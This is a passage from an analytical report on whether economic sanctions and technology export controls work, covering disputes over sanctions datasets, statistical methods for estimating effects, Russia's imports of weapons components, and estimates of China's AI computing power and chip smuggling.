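| The evidence could not settle the cause | 3 |
| Sanctions succeeded | 5 |

Of the 18 cases that Pape attributed to force, six were military defeats, seven were retreats under military threat and five were coups or assassinations with foreign backing. Most of the commercial disputes were about compensation for property a government had seized. Most of the five successes were small. For example, the Soviet Union released six British prisoners in 1933, and Canada agreed in 1979 not to move its embassy in Israel to Jerusalem.

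Pape also removed wartime blockades, trade disputes and other cases he thought did not belong in the data. That left 85 cases, so his success rate is 5/85, or 6 percent. Dividing the 5 successes by the original 115 cases gives 4 percent, and most people quote something in between.

Some of his corrections are hard to dispute. India imposed sanctions in July 1948 on Hyderabad, a princely state that had refused to join it in 1947, and in September the Indian army conquered the state in four days. The 1990 edition counted this as a success for sanctions, but the 2007 edition scores it 4 × 2 = 8, a failure. The 2007 edition still scores Nigeria's blockade of the breakaway state of Biafra 4 × 3 = 12, a success, although Biafra fell only when some 200,000 Nigerian troops overran it after two and a half years of war.

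However, Pape rechecked only the successes. His method would not have found any successes that the original team had wrongly scored as failures, so it could lower the number of successes but not raise it.

Kimberly Ann Elliott, one of the original team, replied in 1998 that the study had examined whether sanctions contributed to an outcome, not whether they caused it. Pape maintained his view in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. They disagreed largely because they were asking different questions. Pape wanted to know whether sanctions can replace military force, and a blockade that helps an army win doesn't show that they can. A government deciding whether to add sanctions to other kinds of pressure needs to know whether they would contribute. According to the National Academies' *International Conflict Resolution After the Cold War* (2000), optimists welcomed the 34 percent figure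 as higher than sceptics had claimed, while sceptics questioned its validity.

### Suez under both codings

The Suez crisis shows how much can depend on one point on a four-point scale. British and French troops invaded Egypt on 5 November 1956, after its government took control of the Suez Canal. To get them out, the United States refused Britain the dollar credits it needed to buy oil and threatened to block it from borrowing from the International Monetary Fund while the pound was weak. Britain and France accepted a ceasefire on 6 November and agreed in early December to withdraw all their forces.

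Hufbauer and colleagues give the policy result a 4, because the United States got what it wanted, and the contribution of sanctions a 3. They multiply the two scores to get 12, which counts as a success.

Pape attributes the retreat to a Soviet ultimatum to Britain and France on 5 November, which hinted at a rocket attack. His best evidence is a secret telegram that Anthony Eden, the British prime minister, sent to President Eisenhower on 7 November. Eden gave the danger of a major war as his reason for retreating and did not mention American economic pressure. Pape says the contrary account rests on the memoirs of Harold Macmillan, then Britain's finance minister. On Pape's reading, the sanctions made no real contribution. That would score a 2 on the other team's scale and lower the product to 8, which counts as a failure.

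The telegram is good evidence about the ceasefire but not about the withdrawal, which Britain and France agreed to about a month later. Eden was also writing to the president who had applied the financial pressure, so his silence about it does not prove that it was unimportant. On 6 November he had told the French prime minister, "I can't go it alone without the United States", which could refer to money, protection or both. When threats are made within days of each other, Pape's own rule is to call the case indeterminate unless the decision-makers' statements settle the matter. Indeterminate seems a better coding for Suez than success or failure.

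### Threats that leave no sanction to count

Both teams mostly counted sanctions that a government had actually imposed. The political scientist Daniel Drezner and others have pointed out that this produces a selection effect. A target that expects to give in has good reason to do so when threatened, before it suffers any loss, so governments impose sanctions mainly on targets that have already decided to hold out.

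Suppose there are 100 disputes in which a sender threatens sanctions. The threat alone settles 40 of them. The sender imposes sanctions in the other 60 and succeeds in 15. Counting only imposed sanctions gives a success rate of 15/60, or 25 percent. Counting threats as well gives (40 + 15)/100, or 55 percent. If the sender made most of its threats in private and historians know of only 10 of the 40 successful threats, the rate appears to be (10 + 15)/(60 + 10), or 36 percent.

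The 2007 data count 9 of the 11 cases that ended with a threat as successes. Without these 11 cases, the overall success rate falls to 61 of 193, or 32 percent. Hufbauer and colleagues acknowledge this "self-selection effect" and say that they may have missed threats made in private. One of the nine successes is also doubtful. Hufbauer and colleagues credit the threat of sanctions with making Greece withdraw from Bulgaria in 1925, but according to Pape, the League of Nations had rejected sanctions and chosen a naval demonstration.

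Counting threats would not remove the bias completely, because failed threats that senders drop are also easy to miss. If another 20 threats in the example had failed and been dropped, the true rate would be 55/120, or 46 percent.

The later Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions dataset covers about 1,400 cases from 1945 to 2005, including threats as well as imposed sanctions. Bapat and colleagues used it to test which features of an episode are associated with success, trying each in combination with many others. The involvement of international institutions and severe costs to the target were fairly consistently associated with success. Most of the other features mattered only in some statistical models. The results also differed between threats and imposed sanctions, as one would expect if easier targets tend to give in when threatened.

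The finding about costs supports Hufbauer and colleagues. Excluding Iraq, they estimate that targets lost an average of 3.3 percent of national income when sanctions succeeded and 1.6 percent when they failed. Pape found no significant relation between the target's losses and success, but he had only five clear successes, so he was unlikely to detect one even if it existed.

The Global Sanctions Data Base, which starts in 1950, has more grades of outcome, including partial success, negotiated settlement and sanctions still in force. The economists who maintain it reported in 2020 that the success rate had risen until about 1995 and then fallen. Such trends are hard to interpret because recent sanctions are more likely to still be in force. If 30 sanctions have succeeded, 30 have failed and 40 are continuing, the success rate is 50 percent of finished cases but 30 percent of all cases.

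CNAS's *When Do Economic Sanctions Work Best?* (2019) reports the usual summary of this research, that trade and financial sanctions bring some meaningful change in the target's behaviour about 40 percent of the time. This figure is higher than the other two partly because "some meaningful change" is an easier standard to meet.

### Compared with what?

Governments have used sanctions increasingly often, while many scholars have continued to deny that sanctions are useful. Baldwin, a political scientist, argues in *The Sanctions Debate and the Logic of Choice* that the two groups are "talking about different things". A success rate measures how often a tool works, but a government choosing between sanctions, force, diplomacy and doing nothing needs to know which offers the best return for its cost.

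A simple version of this comparison is

net benefit = p × V − C

where p is the chance of success, V is what success is worth and C is the cost to the sender. Suppose the aim is worth 100. Sanctions have a 10 percent chance of achieving it and cost 4, so their net benefit is 10 − 4 = 6. A war has a 60 percent chance and costs 80, so its net benefit is 60 − 80 = −20. Doing nothing gives 0. Sanctions are the best choice here even though they fail nine times out of ten. If the war cost only 40, its net benefit would be 20 and it would be the better choice. The success rate of sanctions is the same in both cases.

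Baldwin also wants to count degrees of success. If the same sanctions have a further 20 percent chance of winning a partial concession worth 30, that adds 6 to their value and doubles their net benefit. An analyst who records only full success would miss half of that benefit.

Baldwin's 1985 book counts imposing costs on a target that refuses to comply as a partial success. Pape objects that by this standard sanctions could never fail, whatever the evidence. He is right that imposing costs should not by itself be called success. But the target's costs can still count as a benefit in the comparison, provided that the analyst also counts the sender's own costs, as Schelling's test requires.

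### What carries over to denial

The 34 percent and 5 percent figures do not measure how often technology denial works. Hufbauer and colleagues generally did not score export controls whose only purpose was to block sales of military goods. They included CoCom and ChinCom, its counterpart for China, because the United States and some of its allies also wanted to weaken the communist economies. Pape left out strategic embargoes because the countries imposing them demand nothing of the target and so cannot win a concession.

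The few denial cases that Hufbauer and colleagues scored show how poorly the scale fits denial. CoCom gets 3 × 2 = 6 and ChinCom 1 × 2 = 2, so both count as failures, although the team thought that denying components had held back particular Soviet and Chinese weapons. The cases of India and Pakistan, which built nuclear bombs despite sanctions, also count as failures. Yet the book says that withholding key parts from India, Pakistan, North Korea and Iran had "no doubt added years" to their programmes. For a government that wanted delay, this would be at least a partial success. The book doesn't estimate how many years were added, so it can't show whether the delay justified the sanctions.

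The nine successes at weakening military potential are not much of a guide either, because none was a peacetime embargo on a rival great power. They include cases from both world wars and the Falklands War, and the pressure that stopped South Korea and Taiwan, two American allies, from pursuing nuclear weapons.

According to Hufbauer and colleagues, the legal scholar Michael Malloy would judge sanctions by whether they achieve their immediate purpose of denying goods, markets or finance, separately from the foreign policy they serve. This standard suits technology denial better. For chip controls, it would measure the first step in the chain of effects, and the later steps would need other evidence.

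The findings about which governments concede are the least useful for judging technology denial. Sanctions succeeded in 46 percent of cases where relations had been cordial and 19 percent where they had been hostile. They succeeded in 47 percent of cases against democracies and 28 percent against autocracies. A friendly government may concede to protect the relationship, and a democratic one may face voters who want the sanctions lifted. But denial does not depend on a concession, because a country's factories lack a machine it cannot buy, whatever its form of government or foreign relations.

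The same is true of one of Pape's main reasons why sanctions fail, that nationalism makes people willing to suffer rather than submit. Their defiance makes coercion fail, but it doesn't supply the missing goods. His other main reason, substitution, matters a great deal for denial. Britain depended more on imported food in the First World War than in the Napoleonic Wars, and more still in the Second, but blockades failed to starve it because its ability to cope with shortages grew even faster.

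The research on alternative suppliers also applies to technology denial. In the nuclear cases, other countries were often willing to sell what the United States withheld. Hufbauer and colleagues studied 28 American sanctions in force in 1999 and found that they greatly reduced trade between the target and the United States, but the evidence that they reduced the target's total trade was weak. An analyst who looked only at American exports would have greatly overestimated the effect on total trade.

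Their advice to impose sanctions suddenly and at full strength probably applies even more to denial than to coercion, because a warning that may persuade a coerced country to concede mainly gives it time to stockpile when the aim is denial.

Studies of technology denial can miss cases, much as sanctions research misses threats. An exporter who expects a refusal may never apply for a licence, and a foreign buyer may not bother to ask for a quotation. In either case, no blocked sale is recorded. The Pentagon's 1985 study, which valued the controls by examining licence applications, would have missed these sales even if it had valued every refusal correctly.

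## Statistical comparisons with firms and countries not targeted

The sanctions datasets record what targets did under pressure, but not what they would have done without it. Economists try to estimate this from firms or countries that the policy did not target. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely their behavior matches what the target would have done without the policy.

### Three ways to build a comparison

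Difference-in-differences compares the change among targeted firms with the change among similar firms that the policy did not target. Suppose controlled firms' sales fall from 100 to 80 while other firms' sales rise from 100 to 110. The estimated effect is

(80 − 100) − (110 − 100) = −30

This is correct if the controlled firms would also have grown to 110 without the controls, an assumption called parallel trends. Economists usually check whether the two groups moved together in the years before the policy, but that check can't show whether the policy later changed the comparison group. If the other firms grew only because customers switched to them from the controlled firms, both groups would have stayed at 100 without the controls. The true effect on the controlled firms is then −20, and the method has counted the diverted sales twice.

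An event study examines share prices in the days around an announcement. The analyst uses data from earlier months to estimate how a share normally moves with the market. If the market's movement implies a rise of 1 percent and the share falls by 1.5 percent, the abnormal return is −2.5 percent. To attribute this to the policy, the analyst must assume that investors had not expected the announcement and that no other important news arrived in those days. Even then, the abnormal return measures investors' forecast of the damage, which may be wrong.

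Synthetic control suits a single target, such as a country with no obvious twin. A computer chooses a weighted blend of untargeted countries that matches the target as closely as possible before the policy. No weight can be negative, and together they must add up to 1. The effect in year t is then

effect = Y(target, t) − Σ w(j) × Y(j, t)

where Y is the outcome and w(j) is the weight on country j. The method assumes that the blend would have gone on tracking the target, and that the policy neither helped nor hurt the countries in it.

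### Iran and its synthetic twin

In 2012 the United States and the European Union imposed much harsher sanctions on Iran's oil exports and banks. In *The Effect of International Sanctions on the Size of the Middle Class*, Farzanegan and Habibi (2025) estimated how these sanctions affected Iran's middle class, defined as people living on $11 to $110 a day. They compared Iran with a synthetic Iran, a computed weighted average of countries drawn from 19 candidates. It was 31 percent Qatar, 24 percent Tunisia, 20 percent Nigeria, 19 percent Azerbaijan and 6 percent Malaysia. The synthetic Iran closely matched the real one before the sanctions. From 1996 to 2010, the middle class grew from 30.5 to 64.9 percent of the population in the real Iran and from 30.8 to 63.3 percent in the synthetic one.

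After 2012 the middle class shrank in the real Iran and kept growing in the synthetic one. The gap averaged 11 percentage points from 2012 to 2019 and passed 20 points in 2019. It narrowed slightly in 2016, when a nuclear agreement brought some relief from sanctions, as one would expect if sanctions were the cause. Farzanegan and Habibi also left out each of the five countries in turn, and the result did not depend on any one of them.

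Using a different blend of comparison countries, they found that income per person was about a fifth lower than it would have been without sanctions. Other synthetic-control studies give similar figures for the whole economy. *An estimation of the economic cost of recent sanctions on Iran* (Gharehgozli, 2017) put the loss at more than 17 percent of GDP, and *Who is afraid of sanctions?* (Ghomi, 2022) found a peak loss of 19.1 percent four years after the sanctions began.

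The size of these losses is less certain than their direction. Qatar, Nigeria and Azerbaijan all export oil or gas, and may have gained customers when buyers turned away from Iran. If so, the synthetic Iran was too rich and the estimated loss too large. Tunisia's 2011 revolution and the blockade of Qatar by its neighbours in 2017 would have had the opposite effect. Leaving out one country at a time does not remove a bias that several of them share. The two economists' revised estimate for the middle class is 17 points, or 12 with a related method.

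A shrinking middle class also does not necessarily mean a weaker army. Farzanegan used the same method in *The Effects of International Sanctions on Military Spending of Iran* (2019) and found that defence spending per head was about $119 a year lower in 2013 to 2015, a drop equal to 54 percent of its 2012 level. Yet the literature survey *Understanding Economic Sanctions on Iran* (2023) reports that the sanctions did not change the government's behaviour, and cites research associating them with significant advances in Iranian missiles.

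### Russia's imports of battlefield goods

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union, Japan and other countries restricted exports to Russia of 50 types of goods that Russian weapons makers need, from chips and radio parts to bearings and machine tools. The KSE Institute, a research centre at the Kyiv School of Economics, tracks this trade every quarter. The July edition of its *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) finds that the value of Russia's imports of these goods fell by more than half for an extended period and has not returned to its pre-war level. China's share of these imports rose from 25–30 percent to 75–85 percent.

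Risinger and Hilgenstock attribute the fall to the export controls, though their evidence is a before-and-after comparison. Without the controls, Russia would probably have imported more during the war than it did in peacetime, so the drop may understate their effect. Stockpiling complicates the early figures. The April edition of *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) reports that Russia's imports of the most sensitive chips from the Netherlands jumped from about $20 million a month in 2021 to $63 million that December.

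Values can also hide changes in quantity. If spending halves while prices rise by 50 percent, the quantity falls to a third of its earlier level. According to research on machinery described in Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions*, some of the growth in China's controlled exports to Russia came entirely from higher prices.

The mark-up Russia pays depends heavily on the benchmark. In 2025 it paid China about 300 percent more than China's other customers did. But for most of the war it paid all its suppliers together less than 50 percent above the world price, and that overall premium appears to have fallen in recent months. Suppose a Chinese part normally costs $10 and the average part on the world market costs $30. A Russian buyer who pays $40 pays 300 percent more than the normal Chinese price but 33 percent more than the world price.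 Not all of the mark-up is due to the controls, because Russia already paid China a premium in 2021, perhaps for better versions of the same goods.

Russia replaced some products more successfully than others. Machine tools are the only group it now imports more of than before, and Chinese prices for them settled at around 300 percent above normal. It probably kept most of its supply of bearings and optical parts by turning to Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Thailand. It did worse with the most sensitive chips. Hong Kong became the largest source, probably in part by re-exporting Western products, but its shipments hardly replaced what the Netherlands alone had sold to Russia.

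India briefly became another route. Russia's monthly imports of Indian electronic components and related goods rose from at most about $10 million in 2023 to $137 million in August 2024, then fell to $7 million in September. A senior US Treasury official had reportedly warned Indian banks in July that they risked sanctions. The timing suggests the warning worked, though some of the trade may have moved elsewhere.

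The trade figures almost certainly miss some of these imports. Russia no longer publishes detailed customs data, so the tracker relies on data from exporting countries, some of which have reason to hide the trade. The United Arab Emirates, which supplied about 5 percent of the goods in 2023, reports nothing at this level of detail. Kazakhstan's data stop in February 2024. The countries that do report account for 97 to 98 percent of Russia's total imports, but their share of its battlefield goods may differ.

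Even an accurate import figure would not show how many weapons Russia could build. Re: Russia's *Sanctions Review* (2024) reports that missile production rose from about 50 a month in 2022 to 115 by the end of 2023. Russia may have given missile factories priority for scarce parts, as Germany did when it took nitrogen from farmers to make explosives. Production might have grown even faster without the controls, but they did not stop it from doubling.

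### Parts recovered from weapons

Ukrainian investigators take apart the weapons that Russia fires at Ukraine. By August 2026 they had found 5,816 foreign components in 202 weapon systems, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine uncovers thousands of Western-made parts hidden inside Russian missiles and drones*. In November Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said that an Iskander-M ballistic missile contained more than 147 foreign parts and a Geran-4 drone more than 46 (h.ua, *Сибіга*, 2026). The parts came from at least eight countries. Livingstone's *US tech found in Russian ballistic missiles* (2026) reports that the foreign parts in the ballistic missiles include American and European ones.

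These finds prove that controlled technology reaches Russian factories, which trade figures alone cannot do. But they are subject to a severe selection effect, because investigators can examine only the weapons Russia managed to build, not those left unfinished for lack of a chip. The count for an Iskander would be 147 whether Russia built ten a month or a hundred. Manufacturing dates would be more informative, since a chip made in 2025 cannot have come from a pre-war stockpile.

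### What American suppliers lost

Studies of American firms have better data, because companies publish accounts and the government publishes the date of each new restriction. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025), a New York Fed study, examines American suppliers with Chinese customers that the Commerce Department had added to its export control lists. The best known of these lists is the Entity List, which names organisations that American firms need a licence to supply.

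Their event study covers 250 cases involving 156 suppliers from 2010 to 2022. In the 20 days after a customer's listing, the supplier's shares lost an average of 2.5 percent relative to the return predicted from market movements. The loss averaged $857 million per supplier, or roughly $130 billion in total. That total combines market reactions across several industries over 12 years, so it is not an estimate of what the October 2022 chip rules cost, although CEPA's *US China Tech Controls Face Problematic Diagnosis* presents it as the cost of new controls in a contest over advanced chips.

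Crosignani and colleagues used difference-in-differences to estimate the effects on business, comparing each affected supplier with others of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China, from three years before the listing to three years after. Affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6 percent and their employment by 6.6 percent, with no significant drop in investment. The suppliers did not find enough new customers at home or in allied countries to replace the Chinese ones.

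To leave out listings that barely mattered to a supplier, the economists dropped 17 of the 156 suppliers because their shares had fallen more after a later listing than after the first. This favours cases in which investors expected harm and so pushes the estimated losses up, though the results are similar, if less precise, with all the suppliers included. Affected suppliers also became 50 to 75 percent more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers who were not on any list. If the comparison firms grew more cautious about China too, the true losses are larger than the estimates.

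The listed Chinese firms replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones, and their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. Foreign firms that already supplied them gained revenue, so some of what American suppliers lost went to companies in allied countries, at least until their own governments adopted similar controls. Counting suppliers does not show whether the replacement parts were as good.

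### Chip companies that grew anyway

For chip companies, the same kind of comparison can make export controls appear good for business. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* sorted the 30 companies that were in a leading semiconductor share index in September 2024 by whether they had told investors that controls affected them. It then compared their research spending in the two years before and after each set of controls.

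| Change over two years | Affected firms | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending after the 2019 Huawei listing | about +30% | about +30% |
| Patent filings after the 2019 Huawei listing | +21% | +12% |
| Research spending after the October 2022 controls | +68% | +27% |

Subtracting one group from the other for 2022 gives an apparent gain of 41 percentage points. But the controls applied to chips for AI data centres, and demand for those chips soared in the same two years. The AI boom helped the affected firms most, so the assumption of parallel trends fails. CSIS itself offers the boom as a likely explanation. The figures show that the controls did not stop these companies from investing much more in research, but the companies might have invested even more without them. Choosing firms from the 2024 index also leaves out any that had done badly enough to drop out. CSIS could not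 test patents after 2022, because applications stay unpublished for 18 months.

Chipmaking equipment companies also did well in China. According to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, the three largest American ones increased their revenue faster there than in the rest of the world every year from 2016 to 2024. Sales by the main Dutch and Japanese producers followed the same pattern. Much of this growth probably came from stockpiling. In July 2024 the heads of two of the companies, ASML and ASM, said that Chinese customers were struggling to "digest" what they had bought and would probably buy less soon. If they did, some of the cost of the controls would appear only in later years.

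American export statistics make much of the three American companies' move to overseas production look like lost sales. In 2016 the companies' equipment sales to China were 1.1 times the value of all such equipment shipped there from the United States. By 2024 the ratio was 3.1. The companies were increasingly supplying China from factories in places such as Singapore and Malaysia, which early versions of the controls did not cover. The move probably did eliminate American manufacturing jobs.

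Chinese equipment makers remained small, with 9.6 percent of their home market in 2023 by CSIS's count and 15 percent by another estimate. Research spending at the eight largest listed makers grew very fast before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. That does not fit the claim that the controls set off the boom, but the figures exclude Huawei's equipment subsidiaries, which publish no accounts.

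### Do controls make Chinese firms innovate?

The cleanest test of this question is a study of an older policy. In 2006 the United States drafted a rule to restrict exports to China of 77 categories of civilian goods with military uses. After public comments, officials removed 18 categories and imposed controls on the other 59 in June 2007. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported the controlled goods with firms that had imported only goods in the 18 removed categories.

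Relative to the comparison group, firms affected by the controls imported 89.5 percent less of the restricted goods from the United States and 55.4 percent less from the whole world, so other foreign suppliers made up only part of the loss. But the firms' research spending rose by 49.1 percent and their patent applications by 41.3 percent. Among their Chinese suppliers, patent applications related to the restricted goods more than quadrupled, though from a base of about 0.02 per firm a year.

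Officials chose the 18 exempt categories partly because they mattered less to the Chinese military or were available elsewhere, so the categories are not a random sample. When Liu and colleagues matched firms more closely on size, growth and earlier research, the increase in patents remained clear but the increase in research spending did not. With a third method, which needed a smaller sample, the increase in total patents was no longer statistically significant either. A further weakness of the finding about suppliers is that the economists identified them from tax invoices for 2014, seven years after the rule, so firms that had succeeded in replacing American goods were more likely to be in the sample.

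Although the affected firms did more research, their sales fell by 3.4 percent and their capital by 5.7 percent relative to the comparison group, so the extra research does not mean that the controls backfired overall. Some of it presumably went into replacing goods the firms could no longer buy, which Schelling would count as a cost imposed on the rival. Patents also don't show whether an invention leads to a usable substitute. And a firm that could design around a missing component in 2007 may be unable to design around a missing lithography machine today.

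### Why firm-level results do not add up to national capability

These methods work for firms because there are many of them and the controls affected some more than others, whereas China is a single case. The October 2022 rules applied to the whole country, so a comparison between Chinese firms misses any effect they all shared. Suppose the rules cut every Chinese AI developer's compute by 30 percentage points, and the Entity List cut a listed developer's by another 10. Comparing listed with unlisted developers would show an effect of 10 points, although the listed ones lost 40.

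A synthetic China, built as a weighted average of other countries, would not solve this problem. The average can't be larger than its largest member, and only the United States has an AI industry big enough to match China's. But the United States imposes the controls and may receive the equipment that China cannot buy. ASML's finance chief told investors in 2024 that the company forecasts sales from worldwide demand for chips, wherever the factories are. A machine refused to China may therefore end up in Arizona, which would make the United States look stronger in the comparison.

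Stockpiling distorts the timing of purchases. If a chipmaker normally buys 100 machines a year but buys 150 in the year before a control and 50 in the year after, a before-and-after comparison shows a fall of 100, even though its total over the two years has not changed. If the control then stops sales completely, the stockpiled machines will keep the factory running for a while, and a study of its output that ends too soon will find no effect.

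Subsidies are even harder to handle. If Beijing pays firms under export controls to replace foreign technology, a comparison measures the combined effect of the controls and the money. Counting both as the effect of the controls is correct if the controls caused the subsidies, but not if China would have paid them anyway. The equipment maker Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, before the Biden administration's controls.

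Controls also change what untargeted firms do. In 2019 the Chinese memory maker YMTC and its suppliers had more than 800 people working full-time to remove American technology from YMTC's supply chain. According to CSIS, no significant American controls applied to YMTC at the time. A researcher would have placed it in the comparison group, even though fear of future controls had already changed its business.

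Finally, these studies estimate averages, while a country's standing in frontier AI depends on its best few laboratories. Suppose controls halve the compute of 19 out of 20 Chinese developers, but the twentieth still gets all the chips it needs. The average loss is nearly half, but China's best model may be as good as it would have been without the controls.

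## Counting the computing power that reached China

Analysts try to count the chips available to China's AI developers because comparisons between firms cannot show how much compute those developers have. They add up the chips that foreign companies sold to China legally, chips that China made, smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Sellers' accounts cover the legal imports fairly well. Smuggled and rented chips leave far fewer records, and together they probably make up about half of the total.

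### From chips to compute

Counting chips is misleading because they differ so much in speed. Nvidia's H20 can do only about 15 percent as many calculations per second as its H100. Analysts therefore convert chip counts into H100-equivalents. *AI Chip Owners*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, rates each chip by dividing its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 is rated at 2.3, so one million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

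The compute that a country can actually use also depends on how many of its chips are running. The full sum is

C = Σ n(i) × p(i) × u(i)

where n(i) is the number of chips of type i, p(i) is their performance relative to an H100 and u(i) is the share in use. Here is an invented example:

| Source | Chips | Performance | Share in use | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 1,000,000 | 0.2 | 90% | 180,000 |
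| Domestic production | 500,000 | 0.6 | 70% | 210,000 |
| Known total | | | | 390,000 |

If smuggling adds between 100,000 and 600,000 chips, the country has between 490,000 and 990,000 in total, so uncertainty about smuggling can double the estimate. If it would have had 1.2 million without export controls, the controls removed 59 percent of its compute if smuggling was low and 18 percent if it was high. Counting the known chips more carefully would hardly help, because a 10 percent error in that count changes the total by only 39,000.

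Most published estimates don't adjust for the share of chips in use, so they overstate the computing power in operation. Some chips burn out, and others have been sold but not yet installed. Epoch AI points out that sellers record revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers. The chips may not be running in a data centre until months later.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* is the most complete public attempt to add up China's computing power. It covers chips acquired up to about the end of 2025.

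| Source | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1,345,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The range for the total runs from the sum of the four low ends to the sum of the four high ends. If the errors are independent, this range is wider than necessary, because all four amounts would seldom be at the bottom of their ranges at once. But some extra width is sensible, since the ranges for smuggling and rental are partly guesswork.

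### Legal sales

ChinaTalk counts nearly 1.5 million H20s among the chips that China bought legally, about three quarters of the total by number but slightly less than half by computing power. The conversion to computing power is debatable because the H20 has unusually fast memory, which matters a great deal for inference (running a finished model to answer users). ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than an H100 for this purpose. H20 imports therefore add a lot to China's capacity to serve models but little to its capacity to train them.

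The newest legal sales are small. President Trump cleared the H200 for sale to China in December 2025, and the Commerce Department approved about ten Chinese buyers. On 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the quantity shipped was "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Grunewald (2026) estimated in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that about 40,000 had arrived by November. An H200 has about the same rating as an H100, so these chips added less than a tenth to the computing power China had already imported legally.

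Nvidia's low sales in China are due to Chinese policy as well as American controls. After the United States lifted its restrictions on the H20 chip in July 2025, China restricted its import. An analyst who attributes every lost Nvidia sale to American controls would therefore overstate their effect.

### What Huawei can make

Huawei's Ascend chips account for more than three quarters of the domestic compute in ChinaTalk's table. US officials expected the company to make only a few hundred thousand advanced AI chips in 2025. Epoch AI estimates 800,000 for that year and expects 1.5 million in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. That would be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's production that year, and no more than 6 percent at the upper end of Epoch's margin of error.

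Huawei reportedly expects to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. It also expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips, up from $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). That works out to $8,000 a chip, whereas Epoch assumes a price of about $20,000 for the best model. The difference may come from cheaper models or from chips that Huawei installs in its own data centres without selling them. If these don't explain it, the unit count is too high.

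Units are also a poor guide to growth because Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, is in one respect weaker than the 910C it follows. ChinaTalk's figures rate a 910C at about three quarters of an H100, and Epoch rates the 950 at about half. The likely reason is yield. If defects fall at random on a silicon wafer, the share of usable chips is

Y = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die, the single piece of silicon that a factory cuts from the wafer. The 910C has two dies of about 6.65 square centimetres and the 950 has two of about 4. With an invented defect rate of 0.2, the larger die has a yield of 26 percent and the smaller one 45 percent. Huawei gave up performance per chip to get more working chips from each wafer.

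A teardown found that Huawei's Ascend 910C contained dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that also makes Nvidia's chips. The Ascend 950 depends much more on the less advanced factories of SMIC. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for millions of Ascend dies a month, and conservatively put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month. It therefore forecast that SMIC would stop being the bottleneck.

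High-bandwidth memory took its place. Epoch reached its figure of 1.5 million by working out how many chips each supply of memory could support.

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign stockpile, plus memory smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

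A third of the chips depend on foreign memory. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million memory stacks before the December 2024 controls took effect, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Output has stayed high partly because the factories had stocks, as with German ball bearings after the bombing of Schweinfurt. Huawei's production in 2025 and 2026 is therefore weak evidence of what it can make without foreign parts.

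The comparison with Nvidia also depends on the measure and the number format. Epoch finds that Nvidia will produce nearly 200 times as much compute as Huawei in 2026, but only 71 times as much memory bandwidth, if one counts only the Ascends that Huawei can make with Chinese high-bandwidth memory. According to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100 and H200, has about as much computing power as three 910Cs or five 950s at full precision. In the 4-bit format that the newest chips use for speed, the best Blackwell equals almost seven 950s, based on Epoch's figures.

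These ratings are all theoretical and ignore software, so they probably overstate how well Huawei's chips perform in practice. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reported that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of compute in China, but its database left out smuggled chips at the time. ChinaTalk counted about 700,000 H100-equivalents in China from Huawei and 440,000 from legal Nvidia sales. If smuggled Nvidia chips added more than about 260,000 H100-equivalents, Nvidia would still be ahead of Huawei.

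### Estimating what smugglers delivered

In a June report, the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Those chips would account for 1 to 40 percent of the training compute China acquired that year. CNAS used a probabilistic model to extrapolate from known cases. Later estimates take the same approach with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for each unknown from a plausible range, calculates the total, and repeats this many thousands of times.

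Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the same quantity in two ways. One estimate starts with chips that left legitimate supply chains. Indictments and press investigations allege that about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, went missing or were on their way to China by the end of 2025. Epoch lowers this number because some allegations may be false, then raises it to account for undiscovered cases. It assumes that investigators detect between 10 and 80 percent of diverted compute, most likely about 25 percent. Under that assumption, if they know of 100,000 smuggled chips, the real number is between 125,000 and 1 million. Epoch based the 25 percent figure partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, since nobody has measured the rate for chips.

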